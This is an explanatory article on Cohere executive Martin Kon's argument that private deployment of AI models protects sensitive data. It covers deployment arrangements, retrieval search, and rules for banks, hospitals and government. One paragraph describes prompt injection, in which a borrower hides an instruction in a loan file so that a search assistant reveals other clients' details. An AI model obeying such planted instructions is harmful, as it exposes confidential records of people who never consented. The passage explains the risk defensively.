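# Martin Kon on private deployment and data security as AI safety

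## Who is Martin Kon, and what does private deployment of AI mean?

Martin Kon is a business executive who was president and chief operating officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells artificial intelligence to businesses and governments, from 2023 to 2025. Private deployment means running a vendor's AI model inside computer systems that the customer controls. Kon has argued that organisations will trust AI with sensitive work when it is deployed this way, with any cloud provider or none, so that their data never reach the company that made the model.

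Kon's argument for private deployment is mainly about AI security, which means protecting models, systems and data from theft, leaks and tampering. AI safety means preventing harm caused by AI systems, including biased or false outputs, misuse and loss of human control. The two overlap, but Kon has spoken publicly far more about data protection than about safety.

### Kon's career and Cohere's business

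Kon spent nearly 20 years at Boston Consulting Group and Oliver Wyman before becoming finance chief of YouTube, according to BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team*. His official title at YouTube was business finance officer, but Kahn (2022), in *A.I. startup Cohere lands a top YouTube exec*, also listed strategy, business operations and commercial data analytics among his duties. Kahn broke the news of Kon's move to Cohere on 13 December 2022, and Kon started the following February.

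*Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Kon oversaw revenue and fundraising at Cohere, met the main clients and investors, and spoke for the company at conferences and to policymakers. He was therefore responsible for selling the private deployment he argued for. That doesn't make his case wrong, but it is a reason to check it against technical documents and contract terms.

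Hemmadi reported on 28 August 2025 that Kon was giving up the presidency, weeks after Cohere had raised US$500 million. The company's spokesman said the decision was Kon's own; unnamed sources told Hemmadi that Cohere had discussed the possibility with investors. Kon kept a seat on the board and became a senior adviser. *Martin Kon*, a speaker's biography for the MWC Barcelona trade show in March 2026, gives his titles as President Emeritus and Strategic Advisor and still lists the board seat. In September 2026 Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer, one of Kon's two former posts, when the deal closes.

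Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019, and one of them, Aidan Gomez, is its chief executive. Its main product is Command, a family of large language models. A language model is a program, trained on a lot of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Cohere also sells models for search and translation, and a workplace assistant called North. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* that Cohere's revenue reached $240 million in 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that by October 2026 the company had 300 customers, including the Canadian banks RBC and TD, and was raising money at a valuation of C$35.7 billion from investors that included the Canadian government.

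Cohere has no consumer chatbot. Its terms for business customers, *Enterprise data commitments*, state that its products are not intended for personal, family or household purposes.

### One loan file, five arrangements

Training a language model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most of what follows depends on where the weights are stored and who operates the hardware.

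Suppose a bank employee opens a confidential loan file containing a company's accounts, its owner's tax returns and a note about a missed payment, and asks a model to summarise the risks. Software on the employee's computer copies the file's text into a prompt with the question and sends it to whichever machine runs the model. The original file stays in the bank's storage throughout. Encryption can protect the prompt in transit, but the machine ordinarily has to decrypt the text to process it. The machine then sends back the answer, and the systems along the route may keep logs.

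Cohere's *Deployment Options* lists four ways to access its models. It includes air-gapped machines under on-premises deployment, but they differ enough in practice to deserve separate treatment.

The simplest way is API (application programming interface) access, in which the bank's software sends requests over the internet to a model on servers run by the vendor or a cloud company. With Cohere's own API, the text of the loan file leaves the bank for infrastructure that Cohere manages. Cohere logs the prompt and the answer and deletes them automatically after 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements, contract terms and flagged use. If Cohere's systems detect possible misuse, its safety and security staff may read the prompt, including the loan file. The bank can switch off the use of its data for training. It can also apply for "zero data retention", under which Cohere logs no prompts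 or answers. Cohere grants this only to business customers that make extra commitments about their use, because it cannot monitor for misuse in the same way without logs.

The bank could instead call a model hosted by a cloud company, for example through Amazon's Bedrock service. The loan text would then go to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs its own copy of the model. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock does not share this data, that the models are kept in accounts their makers cannot enter, and that the traffic stays within the AWS network. Cohere likewise states that it receives no prompts or answers from such platforms.

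That answer no longer holds for every model. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets Bedrock keep a customer's data and share it with the model's maker, and some models require this setting. A bank can choose a setting with no retention, but that choice applies only in the region where the bank makes it. If an employee's request goes to a region the bank hasn't configured, AWS says each model's default applies there. This matters for data residency, a requirement that data be stored or processed in a given country or region.

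Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets stricter terms for the strongest models, which Google classes as "Advanced AI". These include Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though some model makers exempt customers they approve. To use Claude Fable 5, the customer must also agree to share the data with Anthropic. A bank that uses this model through its trusted cloud company therefore still sends a copy of the loan file to the model's maker. Cohere's models are not on the list, and customers who use them through the cloud do not share their text with Cohere.

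Private deployment starts with a virtual private cloud, or VPC, a section of a public cloud that is isolated for one customer and configured by that customer. Cohere gives the bank a licence, which the bank's engineers use to download container images, packages that hold the model and the software needed to run it. The engineers copy the images into the bank's VPC and start them on rented GPUs, the chips that do the calculation. Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments* says that once the images are copied, the model can run without outside network access. Cohere advertises a set-up time of less than a day, which is unlikely to include the time needed to obtain the hardware.

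The employee notices no difference. The bank's software makes the same calls as before, but it leaves the vendor's access key blank and uses the address of the bank's own deployment, according to Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage*. The question, the loan text and the answer all stay inside the VPC, and the bank's engineers choose where the logs go. The cloud company still owns the physical machines, and the bank relies on it to keep out the cloud company's employees and other customers. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* says that a VPC offers "somewhat less rigorous protection" than the bank's own hardware.

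On-premises deployment removes the cloud company. The same containers run in the bank's own data centre, and the loan text crosses only the bank's internal network. The bank buys the GPUs and servers, keeps the drivers compatible and repairs what breaks. Only people at the bank can now read the file: the employee, the system administrators and anyone with access to the logs. A careless log setting could still show the borrower's tax returns to a technician who shouldn't see them.

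An air-gapped system runs on machines with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. The loan file follows the same path as before, except that no data can leave over an outside network. This isolation makes updates and the employee's work less convenient. An engineer has to download each new image on a connected machine and carry it across, and both the employee's terminal and the loan file have to be inside the isolated network.

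| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the loan text | Who installs updates | Who can cut off service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's API | The vendor | The bank; authorised vendor staff, within the vendor's rules | The vendor | The vendor |
| Cloud-hosted model | The vendor and the cloud company | The bank; the cloud company in limited cases; the vendor for certain models | The cloud company | The cloud company; the vendor, by withdrawing the model |
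| VPC | The vendor and the bank, on rented machines | The bank; the cloud company controls the hardware underneath | The bank, from the vendor's images | The cloud company; the vendor can withhold updates |
| On-premises | The vendor and the bank | The bank | The bank, from the vendor's images | The bank; the vendor can withhold updates |
| Air-gapped | The vendor and the bank | The bank | The bank, by carrying images in | The bank; the vendor can withhold updates |

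The last column describes technical power, and a contract can add legal power. Cohere's instructions use the licence to download the images but don't describe a licence check while the model runs. If the contract ended, the bank might still have a working model but no legal right to use it.

The column on weights also needs a qualification for Cohere, because Deutscher calls the Command models open-source, which usually means the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Where Cohere does this, customers can get the weights without a contract, and Cohere instead sells support, tuning and products built around the model.

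Cohere's promise of "zero access" covers the data that the customer processes, but not all information about the customer's use. Under some commercial agreements, Cohere may receive usage data even from private deployments: how often people use the service, for how long, which features they open and how much text they send in total. This data would not reveal the borrower's name, but it does leave the vendor with a little provider visibility, the ability to see how customers use its model and so to detect misuse. Private deployment otherwise largely removes that visibility.

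Cohere also calls itself cloud-agnostic, meaning that its models can run on any major cloud provider's systems. This is most true of the VPC route, which Cohere supports on any cloud with the necessary hardware. For ready-made hosting, its documentation names services from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Cohere's page about private deployments also lists Model Vault, which gives each customer an isolated platform. Cohere manages that platform, so Model Vault is not private deployment by the definition used here.

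### Why a model that searches documents needs wider access

In the loan example, the employee chose one file, and the model received only that file. A plain chatbot works this way, so it can expose only what people paste into it.

Much of the commercial interest is in using the data companies already hold. When Kon joined Cohere, he told Kahn that 90% of this data is unstructured, meaning text such as emails and contracts rather than database tables, and that language technology was the key to using it. To do that, a model has to find documents that nobody has pasted into the prompt. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation. Gomez said at the time that Cohere was researching it.

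Suppose the employee now asks, "Which of our other borrowers depend on the same guarantor?" The bank has to prepare its archive beforehand, using an embedding model, such as Cohere's Embed, to convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts the question in the same way and looks for documents with similar numbers. A second model, such as Cohere's Rerank, scores those documents by relevance. The system then puts the best passages into the prompt, and a Command model writes an answer from them.

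The first step, building the index, affects privacy most because the embedding model has to process every document the bank wants to make searchable. If the bank uses that model through the vendor's API, the text of the whole archive passes through the vendor's servers before any employee asks a question. Each later question sends out more passages, from unrelated borrowers' files that the employee never opened. With private deployment of all three models, all this text stays inside the bank's systems.

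Cohere's workplace assistant, North, can connect to Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and customers can install it on their own machines, including air-gapped ones (Çelebi, 2025, *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment*). But an air-gapped assistant cannot reach Gmail, because Gmail runs on Google's servers. A bank that wants the assistant to search its email has to keep the email inside the isolated network or open a connection to the outside.

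Wider access also creates a problem within the bank. A search system that can read every loan file could show a junior employee the contents of a file they have no permission to open. The software therefore has to check each person's permissions at every search, and North includes access controls for this purpose. Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text a model reads so that the model follows them. For example, a borrower could submit a file with a hidden instruction to include other clients' details in the summary. A search assistant may have access to the whole archive, so this attack could expose more than it would with a plain chatbot that has only one loan file.

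## What has Kon argued about data, cloud independence and risk?

Kon made his case for private deployment piece by piece, in interviews, a panel discussion and a podcast that appeared between December 2022 and April 2025. Fitted together, the pieces make this argument:

1. A company's most valuable data is its internal text, much of which is sensitive.
2. Companies will not send that text to a model through an outside API.
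3. So the model has to run where the data already is.
4. Companies keep their data in different places, so the vendor must not depend on any one cloud company.

Kon did not present the steps in this order, and the claim that companies refuse outside APIs is stronger than what he said in 2023.

### The value of internal documents

Kon said in December 2022 that 90% of company data is unstructured, but unstructured data, such as advertising brochures, is not always sensitive. He described companies' internal data as sensitive in February 2024, on the Empire Club of Canada's Toronto panel *Charting Canada's AI Future* (2024). He said businesses were even more excited about search than about text generation, because it let them look through "enormous masses of very sensitive internal data" scattered across separate systems. In an interview with CNBC early that year, he said that Cohere's growth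 had come largely from search and retrieval, and that search would be "the real unlock" for business customers.

This was Kon's impression, as a seller, of what buyers wanted. If he was right that the value lies in search, where the model runs matters far more than it would for a tool that drafts emails, because a search system has to process the whole archive.

### Do companies refuse to use outside APIs?

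Kon's main evidence about customers comes from a joint interview with Aidan Gomez in June 2023. VentureBeat asked whether it was a weakness for OpenAI that its business customers might be able to use only Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Kon replied that different companies care about different things. He said he had spoken to more than 100 senior executives since joining Cohere, and many had told him that data privacy and protection mattered to them. They wanted to customise models with their own data in "their safe environment", while meeting their requirements on data residency and who may see which data.

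That is milder than a refusal. Kon did not say how many executives he meant by "many", or that any of them had turned down an outside API. They were also talking to the president of a company that markets its products as private, and some had probably agreed to talk because they already cared about privacy.

Gomez has put the point more strongly than Kon. In McKinsey's *An AI platform tailored for the enterprise*, an interview from about five years after Cohere's founding, he promised customers that "Only you can see your data". He warned that employees who put sensitive documents into outside consumer services expose them to the world, because the vendor will train its model on those documents. That can happen with a consumer chatbot, but customers of business APIs such as Cohere's own can switch off training, so the argument is weak against those APIs. The vendor's logs and the location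 of its servers are better reasons to object to them.

Companies' practice is more mixed than either man's account suggests. At the Empire Club event, Nicole Foster, a director at Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that more than 100,000 organisations used its AI and machine learning services, including federally regulated financial institutions. AWS sponsored the event, and Foster's figure covers many kinds of software and doesn't show how sensitive the data was. Still, her statement is evidence against a general refusal to use AI on someone else's servers.

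Privacy was not the first obstacle for most companies either. Angus Lockheart of the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, told the same audience that only 3.7% of Canadian businesses used AI and that more than 70% were still working out how it could help them. Kon blamed slow Canadian sales on companies adopting technology late and assuming that American suppliers are better, not on concerns about data. He said that 99.9% of Cohere's revenue came from abroad, and that its press releases named San Francisco as a joint headquarters so that Canadian companies would take it seriously.

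Survey evidence doesn't settle the matter. EMARKETER's note on the launch of Cohere's workplace assistant, *Cohere launches private AI platform for sensitive enterprise data*, called data security a major barrier to adoption and reported that 78% of global companies were not fully prepared to deploy tools such as language models. But a company can be unprepared for reasons other than security, such as disorganized files, and the figure does not count companies that considered an outside API and rejected it.

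Sales figures are better evidence, though they are old. Fortune (2024), citing a source briefed on Cohere, reported that the company's annualised revenue had reached about $35 million by the end of March 2024. Anthropic, which sold its models mainly through its own API and through cloud platforms, was projecting more than $850 million by the end of that year. Anthropic's figure was only a projection, and much of the text its customers sent may not have been sensitive. Even so, many businesses were clearly willing to pay for a model on someone else's servers.

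Cohere's own customers seem to have the opposite preference. Sacra's *Cohere Earns 85% From Private Deployments* estimates that about 85% of the company's revenue comes from private deployments, and names Oracle, RBC, Fujitsu and LG among the buyers. Sacra is an outside research firm and Cohere is a private company, so the estimate needs confirmation from Cohere's accounts. Even if it is right, it describes customers who chose a specialist in private deployment, and companies with no objection to an outside API had many other providers to choose from.

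Kon's claim is therefore best supported in a narrower form, that some companies, especially regulated ones, will not send their most sensitive files to an outside API. Demand from these companies is enough to build a business on, but it does not show that organisations in general will trust AI only when they run it themselves.

### Bringing the model to the data

A company that will not let its data leave its own environment has to run the model inside that environment. In a Deloitte podcast released in April 2025, and apparently recorded some months earlier, Kon said on-premises deployment offers the highest data privacy. Cohere's documentation ranks the deployment options the same way.

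In his best-known comparison, Kon likens the kind of model this requires to a Ford pickup truck. He told CNBC that a buyer who needs vehicles for a field service team will enjoy test-driving a Bugatti, but will find it expensive and short of luggage space. "We make F-150s," he said. He used the same comparison on the Empire Club panel to argue that a model must be cheap enough for tens of thousands of employees or millions of customers to use.

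Kon's point about cost also matters for privacy. A vendor can spread the cost of a huge model over all its API customers, while a bank that runs the model privately has to buy or rent the chips itself. An efficient model makes private deployment affordable to more companies.

The comparison also assumes that the buyer does not need the sports car. That is often true for summarising correspondence, but a stronger model may be worth much more for harder work, such as finding an error in a long chain of contracts. Given Google Cloud's data-sharing terms for Claude Fable 5, a bank that wants to use that model there does have to choose between capability and privacy.

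The reasoning also has a gap. A company that already stores its files with Amazon could use a model that Amazon hosts, on terms that keep the text from the model's maker, and its data would stay with a custodian it already trusts. The need to keep data close does not by itself determine whether the added control of a virtual private cloud is worth the extra work, which depends on the customer's rules and staff.

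### Independence from any one cloud

Kon told VentureBeat, "We are, by definition, cloud-agnostic," and said it had been important for Cohere to be able to deploy its models in every cloud environment. Gomez said in the same interview that this matters to customers because many large companies use several clouds, and those that use only one want to keep their power to negotiate.

These are good commercial reasons, but they have little to do with privacy. A model that ran only on Microsoft's cloud could still run in an isolated section that the customer controlled, without its maker ever seeing the data. Cloud independence helps with privacy mainly when a company keeps its files where the model could not otherwise run, such as on a second cloud or in the company's own data centre. For other companies, it protects against high prices and being stuck with one supplier.

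Kon's offer of cloud independence was also rarer when he made it. According to Fortune, Cohere was telling customers in April 2024 that its models were the only proprietary ones available on all four big clouds (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle). Rivals were already spreading across clouds. When Foster thanked the Empire Club panel that February, he listed Anthropic, AI21 and Stability AI beside Cohere among the model makers on AWS.

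Much of the difference had disappeared by 2026. Google Cloud offers both OpenAI's GPT Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable, so the worry that customers would be confined to Azure is out of date. Anthropic has sold Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025.

When a model is available on several clouds, the cloud company usually still hosts it, so this is not the same as private deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic generally do not give customers the weights of their leading models to run themselves, though OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

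Cohere's closer competitors on this point are Google and Mistral, a French AI company. Since 2025 Google has offered its Gemini models on hardware in customers' own data centres, including air-gapped ones. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models and helps companies run them privately. Cohere can still set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by letting customers run its main models, but this is no longer unusual.

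Cohere's independence from cloud companies was limited from the start, because it relied heavily on Google to build its models. Kahn reported in 2022 that Cohere had built them in Google's data centres, on chips that Google designed for AI. Kon told CNBC that Cohere had secured a reserve of Google chips in its early days and was moving towards Nvidia's. "Cloud-agnostic" described where customers could run the finished models. If the relationship with Google had failed, a customer with its own copy of a model could have kept using it, but might have waited a long time for the next version.

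### Investors and the independence of the vendor

Kon also used "independent" in a financial sense. He told CNBC that Cohere had never accepted an investment with conditions, unlike rivals whose backers required them to use particular software or chips. He said Cohere had taken several cheques of the same size in its last funding round so that it could say it was "not beholden to anyone".

Investment contracts are private, so this rests on Kon's word. A company can also depend on an investor without any written condition. Oracle invested in Cohere in 2023, uses Cohere's models in its own business software and runs one of the clouds on which customers can deploy them. Kon told VentureBeat that the major investors were interested in more than getting revenue back, and that Oracle shared Cohere's priorities on data protection. That may well be so, but Oracle still has several stakes in Cohere's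 decisions.

Kon's 2024 claim about conditions no longer fits Cohere's latest funding. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out a government investment of up to C$1.6 billion, in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is meeting its commitments. The company must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada and, by 2030, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country. Kon was describing earlier rounds, so the new conditions don't make his statement false, and the published commitments don't tie Cohere to one cloud provider.

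In *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, McIntyre (2026) reported that opposition MPs were asking how large a stake and how much influence the government would get, and that the state corporation that negotiated the deal had declined to disclose its terms. Schwarz Group, the German retailer leading the funding round, also runs a cloud business, STACKIT, so Cohere again has a cloud operator among its main backers.

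For a customer with a truly private deployment, this matters less than Kon's emphasis implied. If the model runs on a bank's own disconnected machines, no shareholder of Cohere can use it to read the bank's files. Investors could still influence prices, future versions and whether Cohere keeps supporting the product. For such a customer, Cohere's finances mainly affect how long the arrangement will last.

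Cohere's sales pitch has moved from independence towards sovereignty, which usually means keeping AI under the control of a particular country or organisation. When announcing the funding round, Cohere (2026) described itself as a leading provider of "sovereign AI for regulated industries and governments". Kon had already seen the appeal of local suppliers in 2024, when he complained that major German companies were all using Aleph Alpha, which Cohere has since agreed to merge with. He called it a "local hero" with technology nowhere near as good as Cohere's.

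There is a commercial interest behind Kon's argument. According to Sacra, private deployments bring multi-year contracts, which give steadier revenue than charging for each request. Outsiders cannot check Kon's reports of what executives wanted and what investors demanded, so they deserve more caution than the technical parts of his case.

### What Kon said about AI risk

Kon did not call private deployment "safety" in any of six interviews and public appearances from December 2022 to April 2025. The closest he came was "their safe environment", meaning a place where a customer's data is protected. The official biography that MWC Barcelona published while he was Cohere's president calls the company "security-first", and his later one calls it "data-security-focused".

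He did talk about the dangers of AI, but as a separate subject. In 2023 VentureBeat cited a survey in which about 42% of chief executives believed AI could lead to human extinction within ten years, and asked Kon whether he heard this from the companies he dealt with. "I've never heard that," he said. The executives he met worried about bias and the more immediate risks that Gomez had just listed, such as false information and the use of models where the stakes are too high.

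Kon was reporting other people's concerns and gave no view of his own on extinction, whereas Gomez said he ranked existential risks below more immediate ones. Kon's report is weak evidence of what executives believe, since few people would raise extinction when discussing a software purchase.

On the Empire Club panel, Kon said it was extremely important to consider risks such as bias and misinformation, but he rejected the idea of slowing AI down, saying "the horse is out of the barn". He proposed keeping a person in charge of consequential decisions, such as a loan officer who uses the model's research and then decides. He also said AI shows substantially less bias than humans in lending decisions, citing work in financial services but not naming a study. A bank can follow his advice about loan officers just as well with an API as with a model on its own machines.

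Kon told Maclean's for its March 2023 issue that AI needs "reasonable guardrails", but warned that companies could easily become American if Canadian law went too far. A year later he told the panel more bluntly that if Canada imposed onerous rules on copyright, deployment or risk, "we just move to the US, unfortunately". He wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, with no "Czar on top". Cohere has now promised the Canadian government that it will stay in Canada.

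Kon also put a lot of trust in the people who build the technology. He told Maclean's that the speed of progress did not scare him when people with the right values were thinking about it and sometimes losing sleep over it. He cited the best practices that Cohere had drawn up with its competitors OpenAI and AI21 Labs as an example of responsible conduct. That document, published in June 2022, recommends that developers set usage rules for their models and enforce them, for instance by filtering content and monitoring for unusual activity, though private deployment leaves most of that monitoring to the customer.

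## How does private deployment meet the rules of finance, health care and government?

Kon's argument is strongest for regulated organisations that hold other people's confidential records. Private deployment makes it easier for a bank, hospital or government department to follow rules about where its data go and who can read them. It helps much less with rules about whether a model works properly and who is responsible for its mistakes.

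### Finance

Kon has said that many of Cohere's customers are in banking and insurance. In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) regulates most large companies in those industries and issues guidelines on what it expects of them. The guidelines aren't statutes, but OSFI can intervene when an institution falls short, so banks treat them much like law.

Under OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline* (B-10), a bank remains accountable for any work it hands to a supplier and must give OSFI information about the arrangement on request. OSFI also expects to have the same supervisory powers whether the bank or a supplier does the work.

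If the bank sends its loan files through Cohere's API, it therefore has to examine Cohere's servers, staff access and 30-day logs, and be ready to explain them to OSFI. It avoids most of this work if it runs the model in its own data centre. But Cohere is still a supplier. The bank relies on it for updates and repairs, and needs a plan for when the contract ends or if Cohere fails. If the model runs in a VPC, the cloud company is a supplier too.

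The European Union has put similar expectations into law through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025. A financial company must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and those contracts must specify where the supplier will process data. For critical or important functions, the company also needs an exit plan. Private deployment helps with the location requirement because the company chooses where its data is processed, and with the exit plan because the company may be able to keep using its copy of the model while it looks for a replacement. The company probably still has to register the contract if it includes continuing updates and support.

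OSFI's guideline E-23 covers model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or that its staff misuse. The current version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. A broader version takes effect on 1 May 2027. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and to every model they use, whether built or bought, as the law firm Torys explained in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). Institutions will have to inventory their models, rate the risk of each, monitor them and track which ones are no longer in use, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management and AI use*. A bank must do all of this wherever the model runs.

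Apart from any privacy benefit, private deployment lets an organization control when its model changes, which makes the model easier to test and approve. An API vendor can change or retire the model behind its service. Many vendors let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but the vendor decides how long. A bank with its own copy can test one version on old loan files whose outcomes it knows, approve it and leave it unchanged until it has tested the next.

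That control is useful because OSFI, in its letter on *Guideline E-23*, tells institutions to set criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. A Command model running from a fixed image doesn't learn from the questions people ask it, but the search index around it changes each time someone adds a document. The bank could then get a different answer about the same borrower from an unchanged model, so it has to monitor the whole system.

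Having the weights doesn't let the bank explain the model's answers either. Its engineers could inspect every weight and still not know why the model's summary left out a missed payment. Only Cohere knows in detail how it trained the model, so a bank that runs it privately still needs Cohere to answer questions. OSFI added guidance on outside "black-box" models after institutions asked for it, and pointed them back to B-10's rules on suppliers.

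Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) is Cohere's best-known banking customer. The Logic's *Cohere launches AI agent-builder system for businesses, starting with RBC* reported that the bank was buying the workplace assistant North for its staff while access to the product was still limited. The companies then agreed to develop a version called North for Banking, which would connect to RBC's models and internal systems, according to Wealth Professional's *RBC to develop AI platform tailored for financial services*.

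Neither company appears to have published results, such as hours saved or errors found. DMN's *Taps veteran tech executive to lead team* reports RBC's figure that almost 27,000 employees use a tool called RBC Assist. But RBC developed that tool in-house, according to its *Preparing our workforce for a future with AI*, so the tool's popularity is not evidence about North. RBC also trained its own model, ATOM, on financial data and used it in 15 products and processes in 2025.

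TD Bank Group has made a similar agreement, worth up to $25 million over an initial three years. The Canadian Press' *TD Bank announces $25M collaboration with Cohere to facilitate AI adoption* (2026) describes it as a collaboration between Cohere and Layer 6, an AI company that TD bought in 2018. Both banks therefore have their own AI specialists, who can test a model and keep it running. A small insurer faces the same rules from next May with far fewer people, and may find a well-audited cloud service easier to manage.

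### Health care

As an example from health care, Kon said that doctors spend 3.5 hours a day on administration. A typical task is writing discharge notes, which summarise a patient's diagnosis, treatment, medicines and follow-up for whoever takes over their care after they leave hospital.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, arrives at a hospital with a bleeding ulcer. The doctors stop the warfarin and record the decision in that day's notes. A week later, a doctor uses the hospital's software to draft the discharge note. The software collects the admission history, daily notes and test results, and sends them over the internal network to a model on the hospital's own servers. The draft then appears in the patient's record, and neither Cohere nor a cloud company has received any of this information.

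But the draft lists warfarin among the medicines to continue. The admission history mentions the drug several times, but only one later note mentions stopping it. The text reads well, and a doctor will catch the mistake only by comparing the draft with the current medication list. If nobody does, the family doctor may renew a prescription that could cause another bleed.

The same model would make the same mistake through an API. Checking the note takes time, so the hospital saves only a fraction of Kon's 3.5 hours. A doctor can save more time by skipping the check, and the hospital has to guard against that temptation.

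The main US federal law on patient records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rule requires a hospital to have a written contract with any outside company that handles patient records on its behalf. In the contract, the company, known as a business associate, promises to protect the records. A cloud company that stores patient records is a business associate even if the records are encrypted and the company has no key, but a company that only sells software to the hospital and has no access to the records is not.

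This gives private deployment a clear legal advantage. If the model runs on the hospital's own servers, Cohere can be an ordinary software seller under HIPAA. That would change if the hospital let a Cohere engineer look at real discharge notes to fix a fault. If the model runs in a VPC, the hospital still needs a contract with the cloud company. In every case, the hospital must assess the risks, control who can open records and keep logs of who did.

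Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to protect health information against theft, loss and unauthorised use, and running the model internally helps with that. The hospital must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses is as accurate, complete and up to date as the purpose requires. Private deployment does not meet this second duty. The warfarin error falls under it, and the hospital can meet it only by having someone check for such errors.

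Canadian provinces have different rules on where health records may be stored. Ontario's act restricts disclosure outside the province but has no general ban on storing records abroad. In the Canada School of Public Service's *GC Data Conference 2026 Fireside Chat* (2026), Abdi Aidid, a law professor at the University of Toronto, told a government audience that Canadian custodians of health information cannot host it outside the country, which is too broad for Ontario. A hospital therefore has to check its own province's rules before it concludes that the law requires a local model.

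Aidid also pointed out that software can combine harmless pieces of information into an intrusive conclusion, while privacy law mostly protects information that is revealing on its own. For example, a search assistant inside a hospital could combine appointment times, prescriptions and billing codes. An employee might then learn something about a patient that no single document revealed, even though no record had left the hospital.

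Cohere has less evidence to present from health care than from banking. In *Cohere lands significant AI deal with federal innovation department*, Hemmadi (2026) names one health customer for North, Ensemble Health Partners, an American company that develops software for hospitals, but gives no results. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told the conference that some customers choose private deployment because they work in health care.

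Bailey Kacsmar, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, replied that selling privacy this way divides people by who can pay for it. Her objection is especially strong in medicine, where a large teaching hospital may be able to afford the chips and engineers for its own model while a rural clinic sends equally sensitive records to an outside service.

### Government

In February 2024 Kon complained that "Canadian companies don't even call us" (Hemmadi, 2024, *Cohere’s Martin Kon wants corporate Canada to pick up the phone*). For example, he said Deutsche Telekom, SK Telecom, Verizon and Vodafone had shown interest in Cohere, but no Canadian carrier had. He called on Canada's companies and public institutions to adopt Canadian technology, as he said their French and German counterparts had done with local suppliers. The Canadian carrier Bell has since become a customer of Cohere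 and an investor in it.

The federal government began with funding. In December 2024 it promised C$240 million towards a data centre in Canada where Cohere would build its next models and other start-ups could rent computing power, according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks by the Deputy Prime Minister announcing $240 million for Cohere* (2024). It completed the deal the following March, as part of a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025). The money paid for the capacity to build AI in Canada and did not make the government a user of Cohere's models.

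On 19 August 2025 two Canadian ministers signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere to explore using AI in the public service (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools* that the memorandum was non-binding and involved no financial commitment. Some agencies were already customers, including the Communications Security Establishment, which handles electronic intelligence. Kon stepped down as Cohere's president later that month, before the company signed the larger contracts.

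Those contracts are still small. In November 2025 Shared Services Canada, which runs federal computing, agreed to pay C$339,000 for models to use in CanChat, the government's internal assistant. The department planned to spend C$2.17 billion on federal IT that year, according to *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere’s tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026).

In April 2026 the innovation department announced that up to 1,400 of its roughly 5,900 employees would get North to search, summarise, draft, support decisions and automate tasks. The award notice, CanadaBuys' *PR22111*, lists a price of C$965,790 for twelve months from 31 March, or about C$690 per person if all 1,400 use it. The government awarded the contract without competition, citing exclusive rights. The contract covers subscription licences and support, but the notice doesn't specify whose machines North runs on. Public-service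 unions have raised concerns about the effect of AI on their members' jobs. The government has not published results.

Québec signed its own exploratory agreement in June 2026 (McLauchlan, 2026, *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government*). In October, the federal government promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion, more than a thousand times the combined value of the CanChat and North contracts. Kon had asked Canadian institutions to be customers, but so far the federal government has mainly been an investor.

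Under the Treasury Board's Directive on Service and Digital, Canadian federal departments must evaluate computing facilities in Canada as a principal option for sensitive data rated Protected B or higher. Protected B covers information such as medical and tax records. Private deployment in a Canadian data centre fits this rule well, although a foreign cloud company's Canadian site can also qualify.

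The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when software makes or helps to make an administrative decision about someone, such as whether to approve a grant. The department must assess the system's likely impact before using it, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the outcome. If employees use North only to summarise reports, these duties generally don't apply. They could apply once "decision support" includes ranking grant applications, and running North on government servers would not satisfy any of them.

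Aidid argued that the public distrusts AI because people don't yet know whom to call when it goes wrong, as they do with cars and aircraft, which they trust without understanding. Kon's argument, by contrast, concerns an organisation's trust in its supplier. A rejected applicant has no contract with Cohere and gains little from knowing that their file stayed in Ottawa.

### Sovereign AI and the CLOUD Act

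Canada's investment is meant to support "sovereign AI". Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, found that people use the term to mean controlling the data an AI system uses, keeping sensitive information within a country's borders, or being able to build advanced models from scratch. A government can therefore claim progress on sovereign AI while pursuing only the easiest of these.

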